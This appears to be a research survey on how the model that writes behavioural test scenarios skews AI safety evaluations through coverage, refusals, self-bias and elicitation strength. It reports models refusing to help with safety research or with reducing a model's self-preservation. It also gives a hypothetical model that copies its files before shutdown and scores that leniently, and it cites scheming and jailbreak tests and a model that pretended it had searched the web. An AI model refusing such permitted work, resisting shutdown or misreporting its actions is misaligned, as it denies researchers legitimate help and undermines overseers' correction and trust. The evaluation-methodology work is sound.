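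The instructions to the scenario writer can also distort the situation. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk et al., 2026) tested whether models would sabotage AI research, using a modified version of Petri with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor. The tests included ordinary research tasks for comparison, but the auditor was told to find misalignment, and it sometimes made these tasks more troubling. For example, it turned a project to improve a model's mathematics into one that trained the model to solve homework problems instead of giving teaching advice, which targets sometimes refused to help with. When Souly and colleagues removed the instruction and adjusted the task descriptions, Sonnet 4.5 refused less often as a target, but a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 refused slightly more often.

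### When the ideation model refuses

Some scenarios are missing because the model declines to write them. Souly and colleagues ran into a similar problem outside their experiments, when Sonnet 4.5 refused to help a researcher format text that contained their scenario descriptions. It objected to research that involved deception or measured harmful capabilities. Sonnet 4.5 also refused to help edit test transcripts so that models would mistake them for real use. It agreed after the researcher added a file explaining why the work mattered, but the pre-release Opus 4.5 still refused. Souly and colleagues describe these incidents as rare.

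In the experiments, where the targets acted as research assistants inside an AI company, both models often refused to work on safety research. They commonly objected to reducing a model's self-preservation or its willingness to report wrongdoing. Claude Opus 4.1 refused much less often, and GPT-5 showed no similar pattern. These were research tasks rather than requests for test scenarios, so the refusal rates may differ for ideation. Still, many behavioural evaluations concern the same subjects, so an evaluator who switches to a newer ideation model could lose scenarios that the older one would have written.

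Refusals also depend on the stated purpose. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examined whether models would help set up experiments on other AI systems. In one setting, when the user said the experiment was not for research, Claude's refusal rate rose from 15–17 per cent to 51 per cent, and Kimi's rose from 13–18 per cent to 55 per cent. In the two settings where, according to the study, refusals would most harm safety research, only Kimi refused, and less than 1 per cent of the time. An ideation model that knows the purpose of a test may therefore refuse few of the most important requests.

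Partial refusals are easy to overlook because the evaluator still gets a set of scenarios. Suppose an evaluator asks for 50 scenarios involving blackmail and 50 milder ones, and the target misbehaves in 50 per cent of the first kind and 10 per cent of the second. The misbehaviour rate across all 100 would be 30 per cent. If the ideation model refuses to write 40 of the blackmail scenarios, the rate across the remaining 60 is about 17 per cent. The evaluator could detect the problem by recording every refused request.

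Format checks can have the same effect. Doleh, Somers and Chinnam (2026), in *Automated Generation of Complexity-Validated Decision Scenarios Using Large Language Models*, gave several models the same prompt for writing decision-making scenarios in four domains. Software discarded any scenario that did not fit a 14-field template, which eliminated all of Gemini 2.5 Pro's scenarios. The scenarios that passed were balanced across the domains for DeepSeek Chat V3, Grok 4 and Llama 4 Maverick, but not for GPT-4o.

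### Whether different models have the same ideas

A second ideation model helps only if it produces situations that the first one missed. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected evidence that models often produce similar ideas. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and sampled 50 answers to each request from each model. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured the similarity of each pair, with 1 as the maximum.

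In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a self-help page. Jiang and colleagues warn that combining several models may therefore add little diversity.

These figures are high partly because the answers responded to the same request. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that Jiang and colleagues' baseline was pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which have a similarity of only about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them exceeded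 0.8. The original same-request pairs still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remained.

Classifying the metaphors by content gave a clearer result. Of 2,150 answers from 43 of the original study's models, 90.2 per cent compared time to a river. The next most common comparison was to a thief, at 4.5 per cent, and the rest were spread across many rarer ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues note that people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and that without human answers to the same request, nobody can tell whether the models are unusually repetitive.

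Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, compared models with people on two creativity tests and on Harry Potter fan fiction. They counted how many responses in one human sample had a close match in a second human sample of the same size. They then replaced the second sample with an equal number of model responses.

| Source of responses | Alternative uses for an object | Naming unrelated words | Fan fiction |
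|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.9% | 89.4% | 88.5% |
| Models, higher randomness | 49.5% | 55.2% | 53.4% |
| Models, lower randomness | 20.8% | 22.0% | 39.9% |

The model figures are averages over five open models. Their responses nearly always resembled something a person had written, but the models missed many of the less typical human responses. When Yang and colleagues pooled the models, each additional one contributed less, and the pool still covered less than the human sample despite containing more responses. All five models were small by current standards, so a frontier model might do better, although larger models had no consistent advantage within the families tested.

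None of these experiments involved writing test scenarios, so they can't show how often ideation models miss the same situations. Suppose three models each miss half of the relevant situations. If their omissions are independent, all three miss only one situation in eight, but if they all miss the same half, using three models is no better than using one. The target's score might then stay much the same whichever model wrote the scenarios, and an evaluator could mistake this stability for evidence of good coverage.

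### Widening and correcting the coverage

The most direct remedy is for a person to decide the proportions. OpenAI chose 100 topics and included five questions on each, from different political perspectives. Souly and colleagues built their scenarios by combining four factors: the purpose of the research, the type of task, whether the target faced modification or replacement, and whether it worked alone. This ensured the auditor covered every combination they wanted and let them see which factors mattered. The purpose of the research had a large effect on refusals, while the threat of replacement made no overall difference.

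Quotas also make it possible to correct the result afterwards. If evaluators report the target's rate in each category, anyone with an estimate of how often each category occurs in real use can put it into the formula and recalculate the total. This works only for the categories the evaluators thought to include, and only if the scenarios within each one are reasonably typical.

Measures of diversity are a poor check on whether the categories are right. The 160 scenarios in *SOTOPIA-TOM* (2026), a test of how models handle private information, had an average similarity of 0.66 within a sector and 0.39 between sectors. The compared texts included each scenario's sector label, which would widen the gap by itself. Even without the labels, the measurement would show only that the scenarios differ from one another, not whether a sector is missing.

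Varied seeds give the ideation model more starting points. Anthropic added 70 seed scenarios in Petri 2.0, and Meridian Labs lets users run the whole library or a selection. Running only a selection changes the coverage too. Rewording the request seems to help less. In an experiment with 15 models and 12 topics, Schaeffer and colleagues found that prompts asking for originality cut the most common idea's share of classifiable answers from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent. The effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, and that rise could have been chance.

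Using several ideation models can offset differences like those between Grok 4 and Kimi K2 in Bloom's experiment. It would have added few of the missing cultural questions, since none of the four models wrote many. Consulting a person who knows the subject, or checking a record of what users ask, is more likely to expose such a gap.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took the second approach at OpenAI. They took conversations from earlier ChatGPT models, removed identifying details, and had a new model write the next reply. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in total. They also made predictions using OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", real prompts selected because earlier models had responded badly to them. For types of disallowed content whose frequency changed by at least half after a release, predictions based on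 the representative sample got the direction of change right in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for the challenging prompts. Since both sets came from real users, this suggests that much of the difference came from how the situations were selected.

For GPT-5.4, the predictions were about as accurate overall as assuming that each type of misbehaviour would stay as common as before. The largest error was a 21-fold underestimate of how often the model would use its search tool as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. Most of the biggest errors came from differences between the simulated and real systems rather than from changes in what users asked.

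Outside evaluators rarely have access to private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of about a million chats from 2023 and 2024. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) found that WildChat predicted the frequency of misbehaviour in recent OpenAI models to within a factor of about three on average. Errors were about 37 times as large for types of misbehaviour associated with longer tasks and tools. Evaluators testing an AI system that runs a company's servers would find little suitable material in WildChat.

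WildChat also produced nearly the same ranking of models as Petri, although the situations were very different. For the 11 models in both comparisons, the two methods ordered 53 of the 55 pairs the same way. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both may be measuring a general difference in quality, driven largely by common failures such as made-up facts. A change of coverage may therefore affect a broad ranking less than it affects the rate of a single behaviour.

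Testing on real conversations also leaves gaps. New products and world events change what people ask, and a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations will probably not appear in a sample of 1 million. Williams and colleagues propose sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling, much as an evaluator can reweight generated scenarios. Someone still has to imagine the situations that arise only when a new model can do things earlier ones couldn't, because neither method covers them.

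## When a model is tested on scenarios it wrote itself

When a model is tested on scenarios it wrote, self-bias can distort its score. A teacher who sat their own exam would have an advantage, because they would have asked about subjects they knew well and would probably repeat any mistakes they had made in the answer key.

Self-preference is a separate bias, in which a model judging responses tends to give its own higher scores. Suppose model A is one of the models being tested. If A writes the scenarios and an unrelated model judges the responses, A can benefit from self-bias but not from self-preference. If an unrelated model writes the scenarios and A judges, the reverse is true. If A does both, both biases may affect the result, and A's score alone can't show how much each contributed.

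### How large the advantage is on exam questions

A high score on a model's own test doesn't prove self-bias, because the model may simply have written an easy test. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, allow for difficulty by comparing the model with a group of reference models that take the same test:

relative performance = model's accuracy ÷ average accuracy of the reference models

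They then check whether the model does better on its own test than on one written by people:

self-bias = relative performance on its own test − relative performance on a human-written test

For example, a model might score 72 per cent on its own test, where the reference models average 60 per cent, and 55 per cent on a human-written test, where they average 50 per cent. Its relative performance is 1.2 on the first and 1.1 on the second, so its self-bias is 0.1.

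Yuan and colleagues had seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, write tests in mathematics and language understanding. Every model took every test, and the seven also served as the reference models. The researchers used two established benchmarks, MATH and MMLU-Pro, as the human-written tests. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. On a test where the reference models average 60 per cent, that is an advantage of about 6 points in mathematics and 3.5 in language understanding.

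Some models did relatively badly on nearly all the model-written tests. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to contamination, meaning that those models had probably seen the human-written benchmarks in training, which inflated their normal performance. Contamination can distort a single model's figure, but it can't explain the averages. The seven models are also the reference group, so their relative performances on any test always average exactly 1, whichever of them have seen the questions before.

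### Mistakes in the answer key

Yuan and colleagues identified three possible sources of the advantage and measured each by changing one part of a test. For writing style, they had a model reword human-written questions and kept the human answers. For wrong answers in the key, they kept the human questions and had the model write the key. For the choice of questions, they had OpenAI's o3-mini reword and answer questions the model had written, because using people would have been impractical.

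| Source of self-bias | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the key | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Writing style | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Self-bias measured directly | 0.103 | 0.058 |

Yuan and colleagues estimated that wrong answers contributed 67 per cent in mathematics and 80 per cent in language understanding. These are shares of the sum of the three parts, which in both subjects is larger than the self-bias measured directly. The parts must therefore overlap, or the method must exaggerate some of them. Even so, wrong answers had by far the largest effect.

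In a hypothetical example, a model writes 100 questions with an answer key that is wrong on 12 of them, which is close to the average error rate in these tests. The writer and a rival model each get 80 of the other 88 questions right. On the 12 faulty questions, the writer repeats its original mistake nine times and the rival makes the same mistake twice, and these answers count as correct because they match the key. The writer scores 89 and the rival 82, although the writer knows no more about the subject and may know less.

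### Reducing self-bias by mixing writers

SILENCER is also the name of Yuan and colleagues' method for removing self-bias. Several models write a test and correct one another in three ways. Each model is given the topics that all the others proposed before it chooses its own. A randomly chosen model rewords each question. Finally, the model that wrote the question is given the other models' answers and can revise its answer key.

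The method then pools the questions, starting with an equal share from each writer. It scores the models on the pooled test and checks how closely the results from each writer's questions match those scores. Writers whose results match well get a larger share, and the calculation repeats until the shares settle. The table shows the effect in mathematics. This experiment used a wider range of reference models, so the starting figure differs from the earlier 0.103.

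| Version of the mathematics test | Self-bias | Correlation with human-written benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.121 | 0.786 |
| With the three corrections | 0.100 | 0.837 |
| Corrected and pooled in equal shares | 0.022 | 0.922 |
| Corrected and pooled in adjusted shares | 0.014 | 0.939 |

Across three subjects and two ways of generating questions, the full method reduced average self-bias from 0.113 to 0.009. The correlation with human-written benchmarks rose from 0.655 to 0.833, so the tests also became better at separating strong models from weak ones. The method used about 30 per cent more tokens.

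Revising the answer keys helped less than expected from the earlier breakdown. On its own, it reduced self-bias in mathematics only from 0.121 to 0.111, probably in part because the original writer still decided each final answer. Even with the full set of corrections, the share of correct answers rose only from 87.7 to 89.2 per cent.

Pooling questions from several models reduced self-bias the most, partly because each model had written a smaller share of the questions it faced. With three writers, that share was about a third, and self-bias fell to 0.031, roughly a third of what it had been. With seven writers, self-bias fell to 0.008. Lengthening the test did not reduce it further. When Yuan and colleagues kept the writers' shares equal and increased the number of questions per subtopic from 50 to 200, self-bias stayed at 0.021.

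Adjusting the shares brought a smaller improvement and carries a risk. The method treats agreement with the pool as a sign of quality, so if most of the writers share a slant, it will give less weight to any writer that doesn't.

### When the same model writes the test and marks it

Self-bias also appears in tasks that have no single right answer, so answer keys can't be the whole explanation. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025, since revised) studied translation with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 texts per language direction, all three translated them, and the model that wrote them scored the translations. The main experiment covered translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, languages with relatively little text for models to learn from.

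Xu and colleagues converted the scores into rankings, because some models mark more generously than others. Their definition of self-bias also differs from Yuan and colleagues':

self-bias = model's average rank on its own test − its average rank on the other models' tests

First place is rank 1, so a negative number means a model ranks itself higher than the others rank it. The average ranks were as follows.

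| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.222 | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | 1.222 | 1.506 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | 1.123 |

Every model came first on its own test. Claude came last on both of the others, and its self-bias was:

1.123 − (1.564 + 1.782) ÷ 2 = −0.550

Someone who used only Claude's test to choose a translator would have picked the model that ranked last on the other two tests. The pattern was slightly less uniform within individual languages, and Gemini showed no self-bias in Kurdish.

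To separate writing from judging, Xu and colleagues also scored translations of the model-written texts with MetricX-QE, an automatic translation metric separate from the three models. In another experiment, the models judged translations of texts written by people.

| Model's jobs | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4.1 | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing only | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Judging only | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
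| Writing and judging | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound, because doing both jobs produced significantly more bias than writing alone for all three models. But for Gemini and GPT-4.1, judging alone produced more bias than doing both. Only Claude was more biased when doing both jobs than when doing either one alone. The rows are not strictly comparable, because the human-written texts differed from the models' texts, but they do suggest that self-preference in judging was a bigger problem than self-bias in writing.

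Earlier studies cited by Xu and colleagues offer some reasons for self-preference. Models can often recognise their own output, and they may favour text they find predictable. Sometimes a model's own answer is better, so not all self-preference is an error. The main weakness of the translation study is that it treats the other two models' rankings as the truth, although those models have their own biases. The writing-only result depends less on this assumption because it was scored with an independent metric.

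### Why a model might find its own texts easier

When a model had to supply a reference translation with each text, it wrote texts it could translate more easily. On Bemba, Gemini's error score was 8.49 when it wrote only the texts and 2.73 when it wrote the translations too. Xu and colleagues suggest that the models avoided texts they could not translate well. But self-bias remained when the models wrote only the texts, so there had to be another cause.

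Their main explanation is repetitive writing. The prompts specified a range of topics, styles and lengths, but in Bemba and Aymara each model reused its own stock patterns. Its texts were more similar to one another than to the other models' texts, even on different topics. In the worst cases, a model got stuck repeating the same words, which happened in 22.3 per cent of Gemini's texts, 5.8 per cent of GPT-4.1's and none of Claude's.

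One of Gemini's Aymara texts, about mobile phones, repeats a single word dozens of times. Gemini's own translation drops the repetition and ends normally. Xu and colleagues argue that a model repairs its own broken text better than its rivals do, but the difference was small. The repetition remained in 90.4 per cent of Gemini's translations of its broken Aymara texts and 94.2 per cent of each rival's. With so few broken texts, this difference could easily be due to chance.

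A second experiment gives better evidence that repetition matters. Xu and colleagues used the independent metric to compare self-bias on each model's 50 most repetitive and 50 least repetitive texts. Self-bias was smaller on the less repetitive texts for all three models, and for Claude it went from −0.205 to slightly above zero. When the models judged the translations themselves, choosing less repetitive texts made no significant difference for GPT-4.1, presumably because its judging bias remained.

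The models' English was much more varied. When they wrote texts in English for translation into Bemba or Aymara, writing bias almost disappeared, ranging from −0.08 to 0.05. This matters because evaluators usually write behavioural evaluations in English. They have more reason to worry about writing bias when they ask a model for scenarios in a language it writes poorly.

### Strong writers and weaker targets

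Xu and colleagues also had the three strong models write and judge a test for three open models. All three judges ranked Gemma 3 27B first, Mistral Large second and Qwen3 32B third. They disagreed most over Qwen3, which GPT-4.1 placed about a quarter of a rank lower than the other two judges did. Xu and colleagues conclude that strong models can reliably test open models when the gap in quality is large.

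This supports pairing a strong writer with a cheap target. The arrangement worked because the strong models were not ranked themselves and so could not inflate their own scores. They could still have favoured open models with a similar writing style, but any such preference was too weak to change the ranking.

The order was also easy to get right, because the average ranks (roughly 1.1, 1.6 and 2.4) were too far apart for a moderate bias to reverse. Ranking two cheap models of similar quality would be a harder test. Agreement about the order is also weak evidence that the absolute scores are accurate, and those scores matter more to an evaluator who wants to know how often one model misbehaves.

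Reversing the roles would have been difficult because, in preliminary trials, the same three open models could not write good enough test material in the less common languages.

### Two studies that found little or no self-bias

In programming tests, by contrast, software can run a model's answer and check whether it works. *AUTOBAXBUILDER* (von Arx, Mündler and colleagues, 2026), a study of automatically written security tests, used two teams of models with no members in common. Each team wrote 40 scenarios asking for the server side of a web application, and programs that tested whether the application worked and tried to break into it. GPT-5 led one team, which also included Claude 4 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 Coder. Gemini 3 Pro led the other, with Grok 4, Llama 3.3 70B and Codestral.

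Both teams' members took both tests, as did six models that had not helped to write either. Von Arx and colleagues used the six models' scores to estimate how a score on one test should translate to the other, given their difference in difficulty. Self-bias would have made each team's members score higher than expected on their own team's test, but the researchers found no significant pattern of this kind. The two tests also ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.93 for working code and 0.91 for code that was both working and secure.

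The comparison is not fully neutral, because all six uninvolved models came from families, such as Claude, GPT or Qwen, that had a member on one of the teams. If an advantage extended to other models in the writer's family, it would have affected the comparison group too, and the analysis could have missed it. Six models are also a small sample for estimating the expected scores.

Still, the tests contained few of the errors that caused most of the self-bias in Yuan and colleagues' study. The system kept a simulated attack only if the attack succeeded against a vulnerable version of the application and failed against a repaired one. Von Arx and colleagues had the system write attacks for 28 existing scenarios, inspected all 71 attacks by hand, and found that one was unsound.

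The other study, *MultivationBench* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026), tested a less clear-cut skill, working out why characters in picture stories behave as they do. Gemini and Grok models helped build the benchmark, and Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast were among the eight models tested. These two scored 5.88 percentage points higher than the other six on exact answers, which could mean that they had an unfair advantage or that they were better at the task.

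Chung and colleagues separated these possibilities by comparing two kinds of question. In one kind, the answer options were standard labels from psychology, such as "safety" or "curiosity". In the other, models had written options specific to the story. A model that benefited from familiar writing should gain more on the second kind:

extra advantage = (score on model-written options − score on standard labels) for related models − the same difference for other models

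The two related models showed no detectable gain from the model-written options. The extra advantage was 0.77 points (95 per cent confidence interval −0.42 to 1.95), and −1.99 points on a second measure, which gives partial credit.

The average for the related group covers only two models, and their results differed widely. Averaged over the two psychological theories in the benchmark, Gemini 3 Flash did about 2 points better on the model-written options than on the standard labels, while Grok 4.1 Fast did about 15 points worse. Both kinds of question also used behaviours that models had picked out from the stories, so an advantage from the choice of situation would have affected both and cancelled out. Chung and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out every effect of similar style.

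### Why the findings differ

The studies disagree less than their headline results suggest, because they gave the writer different amounts of control over the score.

| Study | Source of correct answers | Scoring | Self-bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | The model that wrote the questions | Comparison with the key | 0.103 and 0.058 |
| Xu and colleagues, writing and judging | None | The model that wrote the texts | Each model ranked itself first |
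| Xu and colleagues, writing only | None | Independent metric | Smaller, and close to zero for texts in English |
| von Arx and colleagues | Programs written by a team of models and checked by running them | Software | None detected |
| Chung and colleagues | Human annotators | Comparison with the key | No extra gain on model-written options |

Self-bias was clearest where the model that wrote the scenarios also decided what counted as a good answer, either through an unchecked answer key or by acting as the judge. It shrank or disappeared where people or software made that decision. In MultivationBench, people also removed behaviours that the pictures did not support. The modest family differences in BenchBench fit this pattern, since Zheng and colleagues removed questions with faulty keys before comparing the models.

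Language explains some of the remaining difference. The repetitive texts that gave models an advantage in Bemba and Aymara have no obvious counterpart in English programming tasks.

The studies also define an unbiased result differently. As the baseline, Yuan and colleagues use the model's performance on human-written tests, Xu and colleagues use its rank on other models' tests, von Arx and colleagues use the pattern among uninvolved models, and Chung and colleagues use the model's performance on another kind of question. A model could show no self-bias by one definition but some by another, so the sizes in the table can't be compared directly.

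### Scenarios without an answer key

Behavioural scenarios have no answer key, so a model can't gain from repeating its own factual mistakes, but it may gain from its own view of what counts as the behaviour. Suppose a model regards copying its files before a shutdown as sensible caution. It may copy the files when it is the target. If it is also the ideation model in Petri Bloom, it writes the marking scheme, and it may describe copying files as a mild case that deserves a 3. An independent judge that followed the scheme would give the model a low score. Using a different judge would solve this problem only if someone else also wrote or checked the scheme.

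The effects of style and choice of situation could also carry over from exams to behavioural scenarios. They were small in Yuan and colleagues' exams, adding up to about 0.045 in mathematics and 0.014 in language understanding. But familiarity with an exam question is unlikely to lower a model's score, whereas familiarity with a scenario could make its behaviour better or worse. A target that easily follows a scenario about a company's servers may be quicker to notice that it could copy its files, and so more likely to do it, but it may also be quicker to see that copying them would be wrong.

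Measuring the effect would require a change to Yuan and colleagues' formula. Dividing one rate by another works poorly for rare behaviours. If the reference models misbehave in 1 per cent of runs and the target in 3 per cent, the ratio is 3, and one more bad run in 100 would raise it to 4. Subtraction avoids this:

self-bias = (target's rate − average rate of reference models) on its own scenarios − the same difference on other models' scenarios

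Suppose a target shows self-preservation in 60 per cent of runs on its own scenarios, where the reference models average 40 per cent. On other models' scenarios, the target shows it in 35 per cent of runs and the reference models average 25 per cent. The target is 20 points above the reference average on its own scenarios and 10 points above it on the others, so its self-bias is 10 points. A positive self-bias here makes the target look worse, because it misbehaves more, relative to the reference models, on its own scenarios. This calculation cannot be done for Claude Opus 4.1 from Gupta and colleagues' published Bloom benchmarks, because that model wrote all the scenarios.

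The closest available evidence comes from a second experiment by Xu and colleagues, in which the three models wrote open-ended prompts for chatbots and judged the replies. Self-bias on English prompts was near zero for Gemini (−0.018) and Claude (0.005), but −0.205 for GPT-4.1. Xu and colleagues describe the bias in widely used languages as near zero, which fits only the first two models. GPT-4.1's bias was about the same in English, Korean and Bemba, so a more familiar language did not reduce it.

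That experiment measured the quality of answers, which is a different task from looking for sycophancy or sabotage. It also did not separate writing from judging. But the translation results suggest that it matters more to keep the target from judging than to keep it from writing the scenarios. If a target must be compared on its own scenarios, having an unrelated model judge the transcripts and a person check the marking scheme would remove the most likely sources of error.

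### Separating the roles by company

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI also ran their own safety evaluations on each other's public models, in what Anthropic describes as simultaneous assessments. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and published the results alongside those of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

OpenAI's models did not have a consistent advantage on OpenAI's tests. The Claude models were the best at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, but did less well than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. On factual questions, the Claude models declined to answer as much as 70 per cent of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more things up. In tests of scheming, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates. These results make it unlikely that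 OpenAI's models gained a large, general advantage from being tested by their own developer, but a smaller one could have gone unnoticed because there is no neutral test to compare the results with.

VentureBeat reported that both companies found that reasoning models were resistant to jailbreaks and that general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were more open to misuse. A finding that appears in two separately designed sets of tests is less likely to result from one company's choice of scenarios.

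OpenAI warns against treating its results as an exact comparison, partly because it knows its own models much better than Anthropic's. It also left out tests involving developer messages because the two companies structure them differently. Automated grading was another problem. In one jailbreak test, the Claude models performed about as well as o3 once OpenAI had allowed for the grader's errors.

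Having another company run the tests does not remove self-preference if that company uses one of its own models as the judge and includes its own models in the comparison. The exercise between OpenAI and Anthropic probably did more to widen coverage than to reduce self-preference. According to OpenAI, Anthropic's evaluations included specialised subjects such as whistleblowing, "Spirituality & Gratitude" and "Bizarre Behavior", which helped check OpenAI's models outside the areas it normally prioritises.

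One of OpenAI's tests shows how a developer's own scenarios can put its models at a disadvantage. The test, which covered conflicting instructions, used conversations that people had found by trying to make particular OpenAI models break the developer's rules. OpenAI replayed the user messages to the Claude models, which did better than o3. OpenAI says this was to be expected because the messages targeted its own models' weaknesses, and that other models may have weaknesses the test did not cover. A fair comparison of the two companies' models would have required searching just as hard for Claude's weaknesses.

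## When a forceful scenario writer makes the target look worse

The conversations that OpenAI replayed to the Claude models were aimed at the weaknesses of particular OpenAI models. Other scenarios are difficult for almost any model because they push it towards the behaviour under test. Elicitation strength is how strongly a scenario, or the rollout model conducting it, pushes the target towards that behaviour.

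In the scenario about a company's servers, one ideation model might write only a notice that a replacement will take over at six. Another might add that the replacement will undo months of the target's work, and mention a second server with plenty of free space. Both versions cover the same situation, but the second makes copying the files more tempting. The rollout model can add to the temptation, for instance by writing an email in which an engineer admits that nobody checks the logs.

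A scenario writer's strength differs from coverage because it can vary while the mix of situations stays the same. It also differs from self-bias because a forceful writer can raise the rates of unrelated targets. Using different models as writer and target therefore doesn't solve the problem.

### Three writers and one set of rules

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG*, had three models write tests of how well a model referees Call of Cthulhu, a tabletop role-playing game. They ran all the tests on 22 targets. Players describe in their own words what their characters do, and the referee decides whether the action simply succeeds or needs a dice roll. Risky actions need a roll, so players have a reason to make them sound easy.

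GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each wrote 1,792 samples for the CoC-Seduce benchmark. Of these, 1,536 came from 384 risky situations, each with four versions of the player's statement. In the neutral version, the player just states the action. In the others, the player claims expertise ("authority"), gives a bad scientific argument ("pseudo-logic") or plays down the risk ("omission"). In one situation, a character wants to jump from a rain-soaked tiled roof to a balcony, and in the pseudo-logic version the player argues that the water's surface tension will help the character jump twice as far. The other 256 samples describe routine actions that never need a roll.

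People who knew the game checked every sample and corrected some. Each target then gave a single verdict on each sample, and the researchers compared that verdict with the agreed answer. No judge model scored the results, so a lenient or strict judge can't explain any of the differences.

The targets waived 9.26 per cent of the required rolls on average, and wrongly demanded a roll for only 0.08 per cent of the routine actions. The share of required rolls they waived depended heavily on which model had written the samples.

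| Writer | All wordings | Neutral wording | Three persuasive wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 17.00% | 6.71% | 20.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.7% | 3.8% | 10.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.11% | 0.34% | 2.7% |

(The Claude row and the last column are calculated from the published averages, which is possible because each writer supplied the same number of samples of each kind.)

An evaluator who used only GPT-5.4 to write the scenarios would have concluded that current models are reliable referees, while one who used Gemini 3.5 Flash would have found that the same models waive about one required roll in six.

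Persuasive writing explains only part of this gap. Each model invented its own situations as well as the players' arguments, and the targets did worse on Gemini's situations even when the player made no argument, with a gap between Gemini and GPT of 6.4 points on neutral wording compared with 14.9 overall. Gemini may have described the dangers less plainly, or written more situations in which a sensible referee could rule either way. Chen and colleagues accept that some of the errors on neutral statements may come from ambiguous scenarios or labels.

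It is also unclear which model was the most persuasive. Moving from neutral to persuasive wording raised the rate by about 14 points on Gemini's samples and only 2 points on GPT's, but it tripled the rate on Gemini's samples and multiplied it by eight on GPT's. Settling the question would require all three models to write only the players' statements for the same situations.

More capable models did not always write harder tests. Chen and colleagues note that GPT-5.4, the strongest GPT model among their writers, produced easier samples than Claude did. The hardest samples came from Gemini, a model in Google's faster and cheaper Flash line. Claude's pseudo-logic arguments were about twice as long as Gemini's (an average of 61.7 tokens against 32.5) but had less effect. Claude favoured words such as "biomechanically", while Gemini more often referred to physical details of the scene. Three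 writers are too few to tell which of these differences matters.

The study also allows a rough comparison of strength with coverage. The average rate of waived rolls varied only from 8.4 to 10.4 per cent across the samples' four settings, which ranged from 1920s cities to ancient China. Changing the writer shifted the rate by 15 percentage points, and changing from neutral wording to pseudo-logic shifted it by 13. Balancing the settings but using a single writer would therefore have controlled the smaller source of variation.

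### Whether models resist their own family's arguments

The results appear to show a large family effect. The five GPT models waived 3.53 per cent of required rolls on GPT's samples and 19.30 per cent on the other writers' samples, as if they were better at resisting arguments like their own. The three Gemini models seem to have the opposite tendency, waiving 14.89 per cent on Gemini's samples and 3.50 per cent on the others.

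Both patterns are mostly a result of elicitation strength. GPT's samples were easy for everyone and Gemini's were hard for everyone. A fair test has to ask how a family would do on its own samples if the only things that mattered were how hard the samples are and how error-prone the family is:

expected rate = writer's average × family's average ÷ overall average

The GPT models' average across all three writers was 14.04 per cent. Their expected rate on GPT's samples is therefore:

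2.11 × 14.04 ÷ 9.26 = 3.20

The observed rate of 3.53 per cent is 1.10 times the expected one, so the apparent strong resistance is actually a slight weakness. The same calculation for the Gemini models gives an expected rate of 13.40 per cent and a ratio of 1.11. Chen and colleagues, who also adjusted for the writer's strength and the family's robustness, report ratios of 1.11 for GPT, 0.88 for Claude and 1.11 for Gemini. They conclude there is no evidence of a systematic effect.

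The formula assumes that a harder writer multiplies every family's rate by the same factor. If it instead added the same number of percentage points to each rate, the GPT models' expected rate on GPT's samples would be 6.89 per cent, and they would seem to resist their own family's text after all. But adding makes little sense with rates this close to zero, because it would also predict that the Claude models waive −1.9 per cent of the rolls on GPT's samples.

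A more serious weakness is that the averages in the formula include each family's results on its own samples, which pulls the ratios towards 1. Leaving those results out raises Gemini's ratio from 1.11 to about 1.4, because the Gemini models waived 4.3 times as many rolls on Gemini's samples as on the others, compared with about 3.0 times as many for the other 19 targets. GPT's ratio rises to about 1.2. These increases may still be due to chance, since they are based on three Gemini models and five GPT models, and Claude's ratio suggests the opposite effect. The data are stronger evidence against the dramatic resistance in the raw figures than against a moderate family effect.

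### The same scenarios run by four models

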